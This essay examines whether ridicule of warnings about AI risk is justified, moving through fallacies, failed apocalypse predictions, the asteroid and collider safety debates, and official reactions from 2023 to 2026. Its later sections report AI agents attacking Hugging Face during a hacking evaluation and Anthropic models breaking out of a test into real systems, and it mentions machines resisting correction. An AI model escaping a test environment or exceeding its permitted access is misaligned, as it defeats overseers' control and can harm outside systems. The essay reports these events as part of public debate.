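There isn't much evidence that AI companies lose anything when they are ridiculed. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* says that ridicule "works to keep big tech's claims in check", but Bender and Hanna told Hendrix that most of their podcast's targets either hadn't noticed it or preferred not to draw attention to it. They mentioned one response. "Sparks of AGI", a 2023 paper claiming that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence, cited a 1994 statement on IQ that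 they considered racist. Its lead author contacted them about the reference, which was then removed. Bender declined to credit the podcast, because she had also been complaining about the reference on Twitter. In any case, the fault was in a footnote, and a critic could have pointed it out just as well without ridicule.

The story of the emperor's new clothes is a good comparison for some jokes about AI and a bad one for others. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the child doesn't need an argument because everyone in the street can see that the emperor is naked. Everyone can also see the mistake when Google's chatbot recommends petrol in spaghetti sauce. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a joke about it can't rely on what people can see. The comparison also requires the person laughing to be right, as the child was. In June 2025 it was possible to call the whole technology unimpressive,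 but by the following summer AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a listener who had learned only to laugh at chatbots would have been badly prepared for that.

Bender and Hanna also take on *AI 2027*, in another episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape control. He had risked a fortune in shares to criticise OpenAI, so the argument about people paid to produce hype fits him poorly. The point about solemn debate still applies if the scenario is as empty as Bender and Hanna think.

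### The appeal to ridicule

Logic textbooks list the "appeal to ridicule" as a fallacy, in which someone presents a claim as laughable and concludes that it is false. The conclusion doesn't follow, because true claims can also sound laughable.

In January 1920 *The New York Times* made fun of the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, who thought a rocket could reach the Moon. The newspaper claimed that a rocket would have nothing to push against in empty space, and said Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". But a rocket moves forward by throwing its exhaust backward and needs no air. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

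The editorial was rude and wrong, but it disputed a specific step in Goddard's reasoning, so anyone who knew Newton's laws of motion could have answered it the next morning. If the writer had said only that Goddard had read too much Jules Verne, readers would have had no argument to correct.

People sometimes confuse the fallacy of appeal to ridicule with a good form of argument, which shows step by step that a claim leads to an absurd result. An appeal to ridicule leaves out the steps. Suppose someone says that nobody should ever build a machine that might kill people, and a critic replies that this would rule out cars, ladders and ovens. The reply may get a laugh, but anyone can check each step from the claim to the ladders, and the first speaker can respond by narrowing the claim.

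Ridicule also affects bystanders. Trifunović and her colleagues think jokes about chatbots' blunders teach people to be careful, but the conformity Janes and Olson found could just as easily lead people into a mistake.

Mockery aimed at an industry's leaders can also end up silencing mainly people with less power. Bender and Hanna want to take the powerful down a peg, but a billionaire mocked on a podcast keeps his wealth. A doctoral student who admires the podcast but shares the billionaire's worry about AI may decide never to mention that worry.

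### Two jokes

A technology consultant proposed the equation E = mc² + AI on social media to symbolise AI's growing importance. Many people replied that he was right if AI equals zero. Bender and Hanna enjoyed this joke with Hendrix.

The joke is also a short proof. The people who answered the consultant took his equation literally, though he had used it as decoration. If his equation and Einstein's E = mc² are both true, subtracting Einstein's from his leaves AI = 0.

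The same joke would fail against someone who knew what they were doing. Physicists do add a term to Einstein's formula when an object is moving, and the full version is E² = (mc²)² + (pc)², where p is momentum. A heckler who called out "only if momentum is zero!" would just be stating when the short version applies. So the joke works against the consultant because he made a mistake, and Watts's objection doesn't apply to it.

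This was a joke about hype, but jokes about warnings can work the same way. Cegłowski challenged a specific inference, from intelligence to control, when he remarked that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. Someone worried about AI can answer him, perhaps by pointing out that people who think ahead put food in the carrier.

Suppose a lecturer explains why a machine might resist correction, someone in the audience says, "I've seen that one. Schwarzenegger was great," and everyone laughs. Campaigners often hear jokes like this. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 read out a *Scientific American* article that called the Terminator an "especially persistent foe" of the Future of Life Institute.

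The heckler's remark is false wit by Shaftesbury's own rule. It is hard to say what he is claiming. He might mean that the worry comes from the film, but Turing and Wiener published it more than thirty years before the film came out. He might mean that things in films don't happen, but films also show floods and bank robberies, which do happen. If the lecturer answers either point, the heckler can say he was only joking. He could also have made the same remark, and got the same laugh, if the machine in the next room were already resisting correction.

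The heckler might still be right about AI, and he may have good reasons that he didn't bother to give. The equation joke is no kinder than the film joke. It made a stranger look foolish in front of a large audience, and it may have discouraged other people from sharing their own equations, both the bad ones and a few good ones.

### Laughing at the sceptics

People who believe in AI's powers also mock those who don't. Bender told Hendrix that she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna works, had been labelled "capability deniers". She took the label to refer to abilities that enthusiasts see in language models but she considers an illusion. She didn't say who had used it, so it may have come from people excited about AI rather than people who fear it.

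Clearer cases come from people worried about AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the 2014 warning with Russell and Hawking, co-wrote the mock proof that machines can never be larger than humans. Unlike the Schwarzenegger joke, the proof contains an argument that its targets can answer.

In a 2023 essay for TIME, Tegmark compared the response to AI with *Don't Look Up*, a film in which television hosts joke about an approaching comet that later kills nearly everyone. The comparison mocks sceptics, just as jokes about *The Terminator* mock people who warn about AI. The film's audience knows from the start that the comet is real, but sceptics dispute that the danger from AI is real, and a believer in any imaginary danger could make the same comparison. Tegmark's essay also gave arguments, and a sceptic who ignores them out of annoyance at the film makes the same mistake as someone who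 mocks a warning without addressing the arguments for it.

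## When is it reasonable to dismiss a warning without answering it?

In an ordinary week, someone who follows the news may read warnings about a new virus, a food additive, a solar storm, the national debt and AI. Nobody has time to examine them all, so everyone dismisses some warnings without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with them. People often decide which to dismiss by asking how similar warnings turned out.

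### The record of failed apocalypses

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes the sceptic's case from history. He writes that after the First World War, nearly every Western pundit worried that another war would destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation. Bombers were used in the Second World War, but it killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

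Later generations expected radioactive fallout to sterilise the planet, and then soot from burning cities to block out the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that mass starvation would come in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of raw materials and poison the world. In the 2010s many people believed that global warming would make the Earth uninhabitable.

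Landau-Taylor thinks these fears all spread in the same way. Scholars describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue publicly, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists repeat the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years of waiting, the public loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is always the step from "possible in principle" to "soon".

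He thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. But because the public is so drawn to these stories, he wants a complete argument before he believes one, with no gaps hidden behind graphs or famous names.

His history also contradicts the cruder sceptical argument that people have predicted the end of the world from every new technology. He found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the Industrial Revolution or the early age of electric light. The closest thing was the "coal question", the worry that industrial civilisation would end when coal ran out, and hardly anyone except intellectuals cared about it.

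Some of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list haven't really failed. Nuclear winter is a claim about what would follow a large nuclear war, and nobody has fought one. He argues that smoke from real fires has behaved differently from the smoke in the models, which is a reason to doubt the claim but not a test of it. Some pollution warnings didn't come true partly because governments acted on them. He himself mentions that industry replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

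It can be hard to tell whether people prevented a disaster or none was coming. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999. Very little went wrong in January 2000, so many people remember the "millennium bug" as a panic. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, had expected serious damage despite the corrections, because roughly half of small businesses had done nothing about the problem, and still doesn't know why there was so little.

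A run of failed predictions of apocalypse justifies only limited confidence that the next one will fail. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2). After seven failed predictions, that is 1/9, or about 11%. After a hundred, it is about 1%. The rule assumes that we knew nothing at the start, and a sceptic can fairly reply that we already had good reason to think the world seldom ends. But then most of the sceptic's confidence comes from that earlier knowledge, not from the list of failed predictions.

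### Coffee, tobacco and halibut

algon33 reports in *the doomers were right* that Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admits that he can't understand why anyone finds this kind of argument convincing. He compares it to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander argues that either side can list past cases in its favour. People worried too much about coffee and too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To argue from past false alarms, a sceptic would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has done this. He sees the same fault in an argument he used to like, Stuart Russell's point that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard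 worked out how to produce one. The example proves almost nothing, because anyone who looks for an expert who was wrong will find one.

Landau-Taylor's argument is better than the one about coffee because he tries to cover every technological apocalypse that the public took seriously. But he still had to decide which cases to count. If the reference class is every prediction of mass death, Alexander can add the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, although one of his readers doubted that anyone had predicted those far in advance. If the class is machines that might resist being switched off, there are hardly any past cases. The answer depends largely on which class we choose, and the historical record doesn't settle which one to use.

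Another of Alexander's readers suggested the more useful rule that most threats don't materialise when the person describing them gains from being believed. But the rule doesn't cover people like Turing and Wiener, who had nothing to sell.

### Disasters that leave no historians

A record of past disasters can't include any that killed everyone who might have recorded them. If people on each of 1,000 planets invent ten technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of killing everyone on its planet, people on about 107 planets will survive all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Historians on each of those planets could truthfully write that ten warnings of extinction came to nothing, and so could historians on a planet where all ten technologies were harmless.

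Philosophers disagree about how much survivorship bias weakens the sceptic's argument, since a civilisation is more likely to survive if the dangers are small, and its survival may therefore be some evidence that they are. In any case, the bias can't explain away Ehrlich's failed prediction, because a famine would have left survivors. Many of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list are of this kind, and the fact that they didn't happen is real evidence that people exaggerate.

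### The giggle factor

Astronomers who warned about asteroids also faced the argument from past experience. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalls that people used to laugh and ask, "Yeah, when was the last time?" Astronomers called this "the giggle factor".

In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman (1998) describes how he and a colleague offered a paper on the present danger from impacts to a 1988 conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed the two men a poster. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts, columnists and comedians made fun of him.

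People had some reason to be suspicious of warnings about asteroid impacts. Physicists from the American missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars" had taken up the subject just as the Cold War was ending, and Edward Teller wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. Some of his colleagues had also produced a faulty analysis that exaggerated the danger from small asteroids, which burn up in the atmosphere. The warning was still sound, even though it had self-interested supporters and at least one of the calculations behind it was wrong.

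In 1990 a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to study the threat of an asteroid collision with Earth, reasoning that one was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences. The resulting plan called for six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run for 25 years, or $300 million in all. In the 1990s Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro estimated that the impact of an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people. They thought better estimates of the danger were well worth having, especially because they would cost so little.

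In July 1994 the fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark scars that astronomers could photograph. That year, according to The Planetary Report, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within a decade. In 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that NASA was years behind, having spent only about $2 million a year. But by 2011 astronomers had found more than 90% of the large asteroids, and none of those was on course to hit the Earth.

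The astronomers who warned about asteroids were right even though no asteroid came, because they had warned only of a small chance of a collision, so they don't belong on a list of failed prophets. They also had an advantage over people who worry about superintelligence, since they could watch a similar disaster on another planet when a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

### Black holes on Long Island

A warning about particle colliders sounded just as strange, and inquiry dispelled the fear. In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island was about to start up, and some people feared that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a letter to reassure them but accidentally raised a new worry by mentioning "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that might turn everything they touched into more of the same. He called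 such a disaster "not plausible", but journalists took up the idea.

Physicists then wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* for the laboratory. They found that well-established physical laws firmly ruled out the suggested disasters, but they took the question seriously and wrote that black holes ought to be considered whenever a new machine reaches higher energies.

The same fear returned with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the collider could produce microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, answered that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. Most physicists believe in it, but nobody had directly observed it.

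Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, gave an answer that didn't depend on it:

1. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, also collide with matter. Those with at least the collider's energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times a second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive every second.
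2. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The physicists expected about 10¹⁷ in each of the collider's two largest detectors, so nature had already run the whole experiment on the Earth about 100,000 times.
3. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay.
4. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Those stars still exist, so the black holes either don't form or don't do any damage.

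The last step also addresses the problem that nobody would be left to record the Earth's destruction. People could only find themselves on an Earth that had survived cosmic rays, but they would still be here to notice if neutron stars had disappeared. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider began in 2009 and did no harm, though nobody would have been left to report it if they had destroyed the Earth.

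Someone who laughed at the fear of black holes in 1999 was right that there was no danger, but laughing would not have exposed the weakness in the 2003 answer or produced a better one. Similarly, scoffing at vampires did not explain what villagers had found in the graves.

### What laughter is worth as evidence

Suppose people hear 1,000 warnings, of which 10% are true, and they laugh at 60% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

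| | Laughed at | Not laughed at |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 60 | 40 |
| False warnings | 810 | 90 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, and people laugh at 60 of the true ones and 810 of the false ones. Laughter should then lower a warning's probability of being true from 10% to about 7% (60 out of 870). If people take a warning seriously, its probability rises to about 31% (40 out of 130). But if people laugh at 90% of both the true and the false warnings, 90 of the 900 they laugh at are true. That is still 10%, so laughter doesn't change the probability.

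The table also shows why lists of vindicated prophets prove so little. An author could fill a book with accurate stories about the 60 people who were right although everyone mocked them, and readers might conclude that mockery is a good sign. They wouldn't read about the 810 who were mocked and wrong, because few people buy books about false warnings. Mockery would be a good sign only if people were more likely to mock a true warning than a false one.

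Ten people's laughter is much stronger evidence than one person's if each has judged the warning independently. Each laugh multiplies the odds by 60/90, or two-thirds, so ten of them reduce a 10% probability to about 0.2%. But people rarely laugh independently. If nine of the ten are laughing because the first one did, the ten laughs together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### Big bang, low bar

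Evidence that a warning is probably false may not be enough to justify ignoring it. Huw Price, who described the reputation trap, proposes the slogan "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Doctors already work this way. If a test costs £200 and missing a heart attack does harm equivalent to £1 million, doctors should test every patient whose chance of having one is above 200/1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. They would be right to order these tests even though nearly all of them will find nothing.

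Price, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. In both, who has to prove what depends on which mistake would be worse. A court tries hard to avoid convicting an innocent person, so it puts the burden of proof on the prosecution and lets some guilty people go free. If AI might kill everyone, Price argues, the burden falls on whoever wants to set the concern aside, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly investigating it.

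He uses commercial aviation to estimate roughly how strong a case they would need. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Laughter is far too weak as evidence to bring an estimate of the risk down to that level. It could justify lowering a 10% probability to one in 10 million only if people laughed at false warnings about a million times as often as at true ones.

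Price's main example of an unreasonable dismissal is the *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk fearmongering. He argues that such a dismissal requires more certainty than the editors' expertise could justify, when scientists such as Russell disagreed with them. He doesn't claim that the editors were wrong about AI.

His argument is strongest when taking a warning seriously requires few resources, as it did with telescopes. It is weaker as an argument for banning AI. If AI would cure diseases, a long delay could lead to many deaths, so either banning it or not banning it could be a serious mistake. Evidence that justifies studying a danger may not be enough to justify stopping the technology.

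### The mugger without a weapon

One objection is that we would then base every decision on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says he will use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If you give his claim even one chance in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, so it seems you ought to hand over your wallet. If you still hesitate, he can raise the number of people he threatens to kill.

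New technologies raise the same problem. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the first vaccination had perhaps a 0.000000001% chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. With today's eight billion people, that means 0.08 expected deaths, far fewer than the millions of lives that vaccines save. But if one also counts 10¹⁶ people who might be born later, the same chance means 100,000 expected deaths, and a higher estimate of the future population could make the risk outweigh any benefit.

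Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two replies. First, people in practice have to rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, and the mugger has none. Second, the probabilities people assign to disaster from AI are "very far from tiny".

The second reply depends on whose probabilities one accepts, since a mugger can also claim that his threat is 10% likely. The Irish Times reports two very different estimates. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Another study, involving 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and other experts, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but concludes from the gap between them that "we are clueless".

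If she is right, nobody should rely on any of these numbers, including a very low one. Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times as high as one in 10 million. Someone who wants to dismiss AI risk as they would the mugger's threat therefore needs an argument about AI that shows the true figure is thousands of times lower than that estimate. There may be such an argument.

### Crying wolf

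People accuse someone of crying wolf when that person has given several warnings and nothing has happened. The accusation is fair to some people who warn about AI and unfair to others.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, but the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which, not that any particular dose would.

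Alexander thinks people who ask for safety tests on each larger AI model are in the doctor's position. A call for testing isn't a prediction that the model will be dangerous. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it said it was worried about misuse such as fake news, not extinction, so the model's harmless release is little evidence about warnings of extinction.

The comparison works only if the danger grows. Alexander contrasts the doctor with someone who announces before every election that the other party will abolish democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so people should trust the person predicting it less after each one. Every drug, however, is lethal at some dose, and Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. A sceptic who expects engineers' control over AI to improve as fast as its abilities can reject the comparison.

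Anyone can check a forecast that names a date, and if the predicted event doesn't happen, the forecaster should lose more trust the more confident they were. The Irish Times mentions an Anthropic researcher's forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. Suppose you now think it equally likely that the right figure is 10% or zero. If 2030 passes safely, your confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9). If the forecast had been 90%, your confidence in that figure should fall from 50% to about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Ehrlich confidently predicted famine in the 1970s, so that failed prediction should sharply reduce trust in him, as in the 90% case.

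People also simplify the dates in a forecast as they repeat it. When it was published, *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but its writers' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Many readers will remember only the title, and if 2028 arrives without AGI, they will say the prediction failed. That misreading would be partly the writers' fault, because they chose the title.

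Yudkowsky avoids the problem by refusing to give dates, which is honest if he doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive. But Landau-Taylor notes that people who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly proven wrong. They shouldn't get credit for that, because nothing that has happened so far could have contradicted them. They could still say what they expect to see before then, and by when.

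Astronomers have shown that people can raise a public false alarm and still carry on with their work. In March 1998, some of them announced a small chance that 1997 XF11, an asteroid a mile wide, would hit the Earth in 2028. The announcement made headlines around the world. A day later, astronomers corrected the calculation and reduced the chance to zero. Chapman thought the episode had damaged public confidence and worried that astronomers would look like Chicken Little, the hen who thinks the sky is falling. But they continued to search for asteroids and still received funding for their telescopes.

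## What turned the warnings from a joke into public business?

Warnings about AI reached governments between 2023 and 2026, but officials didn't grow steadily more serious about them. Reporters and a press secretary laughed at one warning in the White House in March 2023, and a spokesman answered another seriously two months later. In February 2025, the hosts of an international summit talked about science fiction. By September 2026, a Republican and a left-wing independent in the US Senate were both responding to a warning about human extinction. The basic argument hardly changed in those years, so it can't explain why the reactions varied so much.

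### Two questions at one briefing

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about two warnings in quick succession. The exchange appears in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI, since "one thousand of the world's smartest people" thought it posed profound risks. He was referring to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called on laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. No laughter is marked in the transcript at this point. Jean-Pierre mentioned the previous October's blueprint for an AI bill of rights and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

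Doocy then quoted an expert who said that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something". Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that there was a process and that the government was taking the matter very seriously. After more laughter, she thanked him "for the drama" and took the next question.

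The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just published an essay in TIME. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone would die. Doocy left out "most likely", which made Yudkowsky sound more certain than he was.

People may have been laughing at the comic understatement of "does not sound good", so the laughter doesn't show that the reporters found extinction absurd. The briefing had earlier covered a school shooting and the arrest of an American journalist in Russia, but the mood was already light because the previous reporter had promised "not a life-or-death question" and then asked whether President Biden would go to a baseball game this season. But people who weren't there learned mainly that the White House had laughed. Asher (2023) put the laugh in the headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter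 Doocy asks if AI development means*.

The same reporter asked the same official both questions, so the comparison is unusually close. But the letter had many more signatories and made a milder claim, and Doocy asked about it without a joke. Any of these differences could explain why nobody laughed.

### One sentence with famous signatures

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

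On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took this warning seriously. In the White House transcript, which marks no laughter, Kirby said that AI held both promise and peril and that "we're taking this extremely seriously".

Kirby's tone was quite different from Jean-Pierre's, but both said that the government was taking AI seriously, and neither announced a new policy. The main change was that nobody treated the question as a joke. The signatories' fame probably helped, and so did the wording, because "risk" is easier to accept than a prediction that everyone will die.

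The mild wording also attracted people who didn't believe stronger claims about the danger. Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read it as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He concluded that he should have paid more attention to that word and should learn not to sign group statements.

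Schneier also agreed with three other researchers that most of the signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. They were guessing, since nobody had asked the signatories. But his case shows that counting the names under a statement doesn't establish how many people believe what the newspapers say it means.

### "Science fiction" in Paris

Governments took up the warnings at international summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on catastrophic risks. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for managing such risks. France held the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes the new name as a sign that the hosts cared less about safety and more about getting people to use AI.

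Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, told the opening ceremony of the Paris AI summit that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI" (China Daily, *AI action summit opens in Paris*, 2025). Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

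Bouverot didn't say in that sentence which ideas were fiction, but Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says, probably rightly, that she was dismissing existential risks. Before the summit, she had said there was no evidence "today" that an AI system could escape human control, and had described the mood around the Bletchley meeting as a bit of a science fiction moment. Her remark about evidence properly answered the warning, because other people could look for evidence and contradict her, whereas the banner contained no claim they could check.

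The organisers also changed what delegates heard. Delegates discussed an international report on AI safety, written by about a hundred scientists, in a back room. Presentations on companies' safety plans took place in hotels around the city. MacCarthy (2025) was delighted, and wrote in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that the Paris summit had given governments an opportunity to "once and for all marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI".

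RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too, though people who call such warnings a distraction might have expected the summit to spend more time on those harms. The hosts seem to have been more interested in investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for France, and Ursula von der Leyen, who had repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, announced a €200 billion fund.

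The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The British government said the statement didn't deal well enough with global governance and national security. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Stuart Russell thought the text did far too little about catastrophic risks and called this "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

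The people giving the warnings were at least as well respected as they had been in 2023. Hinton had since won a Nobel Prize, and Bengio had led the work on the safety report. AI systems had also improved a great deal, and many more people used them. Respected messengers and better technology were therefore not enough to keep the subject on the main stage when the hosts wanted to talk about something else.

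### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken out of a test and got into real computer systems. PBS reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

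That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his warning on X. By the next day it had more than 115 million views, and a day later Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, but earlier warnings of the same kind had far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for the post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had roughly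 a million views in two days.

Coxon's complaint was more specific than many headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that the safety work at these companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

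He also wrote in the post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he is right, some of the calm that outsiders observed before 2026 came from people hiding their worry. His account is second-hand and he gave no names. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

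Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that week to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety "before it is too late".

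More warnings followed in November. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

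### People kept laughing

Much of the scorn remained, but fewer scoffers now called the danger impossible. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, observed left-leaning critics of AI "reflexively" rejecting Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare people. Its writer thought they might be right, but that people who already distrusted the industry reached that conclusion too easily.

The writer then made fun of AI researchers for trading estimates of the chance of extinction. He pictured them introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", and compared this to a late-night dorm conversation. The joke's underlying argument is that nobody has a method for working out these numbers. He still thought the danger was real, and suggested worrying about something people can picture, such as a rogue AI system that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks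 everyone else out.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and told a worried television host that he could relax about dying by 2030. But he also defended Coxon against people who had spread false claims about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thought some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculation, and that Coxon was in a good position to describe what his colleagues believed.

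In a third kind of joke, the writer accepts the warning but reacts with indifference. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* lists nuclear weapons, heat waves and rising seas, and concludes that AI could well destroy humanity but "just needs to get in line". The editorial compares the public to a smoker who knows the harm but keeps smoking, and predicts that people will ask a chatbot how to survive the machine apocalypse. Forlini, who reports on AI every day, sounded tired rather than amused. She began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon hadn't told anyone what to do about it.

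People can joke about a danger that frightens them. In the interview *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* (Shapira), two laid-off Hollywood producers who host a comic podcast about AI discuss whether it might end the world. Jess says, "We're scared." Sophie expects people to die, though not everyone. She also says that if humanity does go down, she wants "a dramatic ending", which on its own might make her sound like a sceptic.

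The audience that laughed at Wennerberg in November 2026 had come to hear Paris Marx talk about his new book. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline", and many of the people there probably already agreed. Their laughter is weak evidence of what anyone else thought, and polls that autumn found that only about a quarter of Americans dismissed the danger. But it does show that some people still found the subject funny after the break-ins, the letter and 150 million views.

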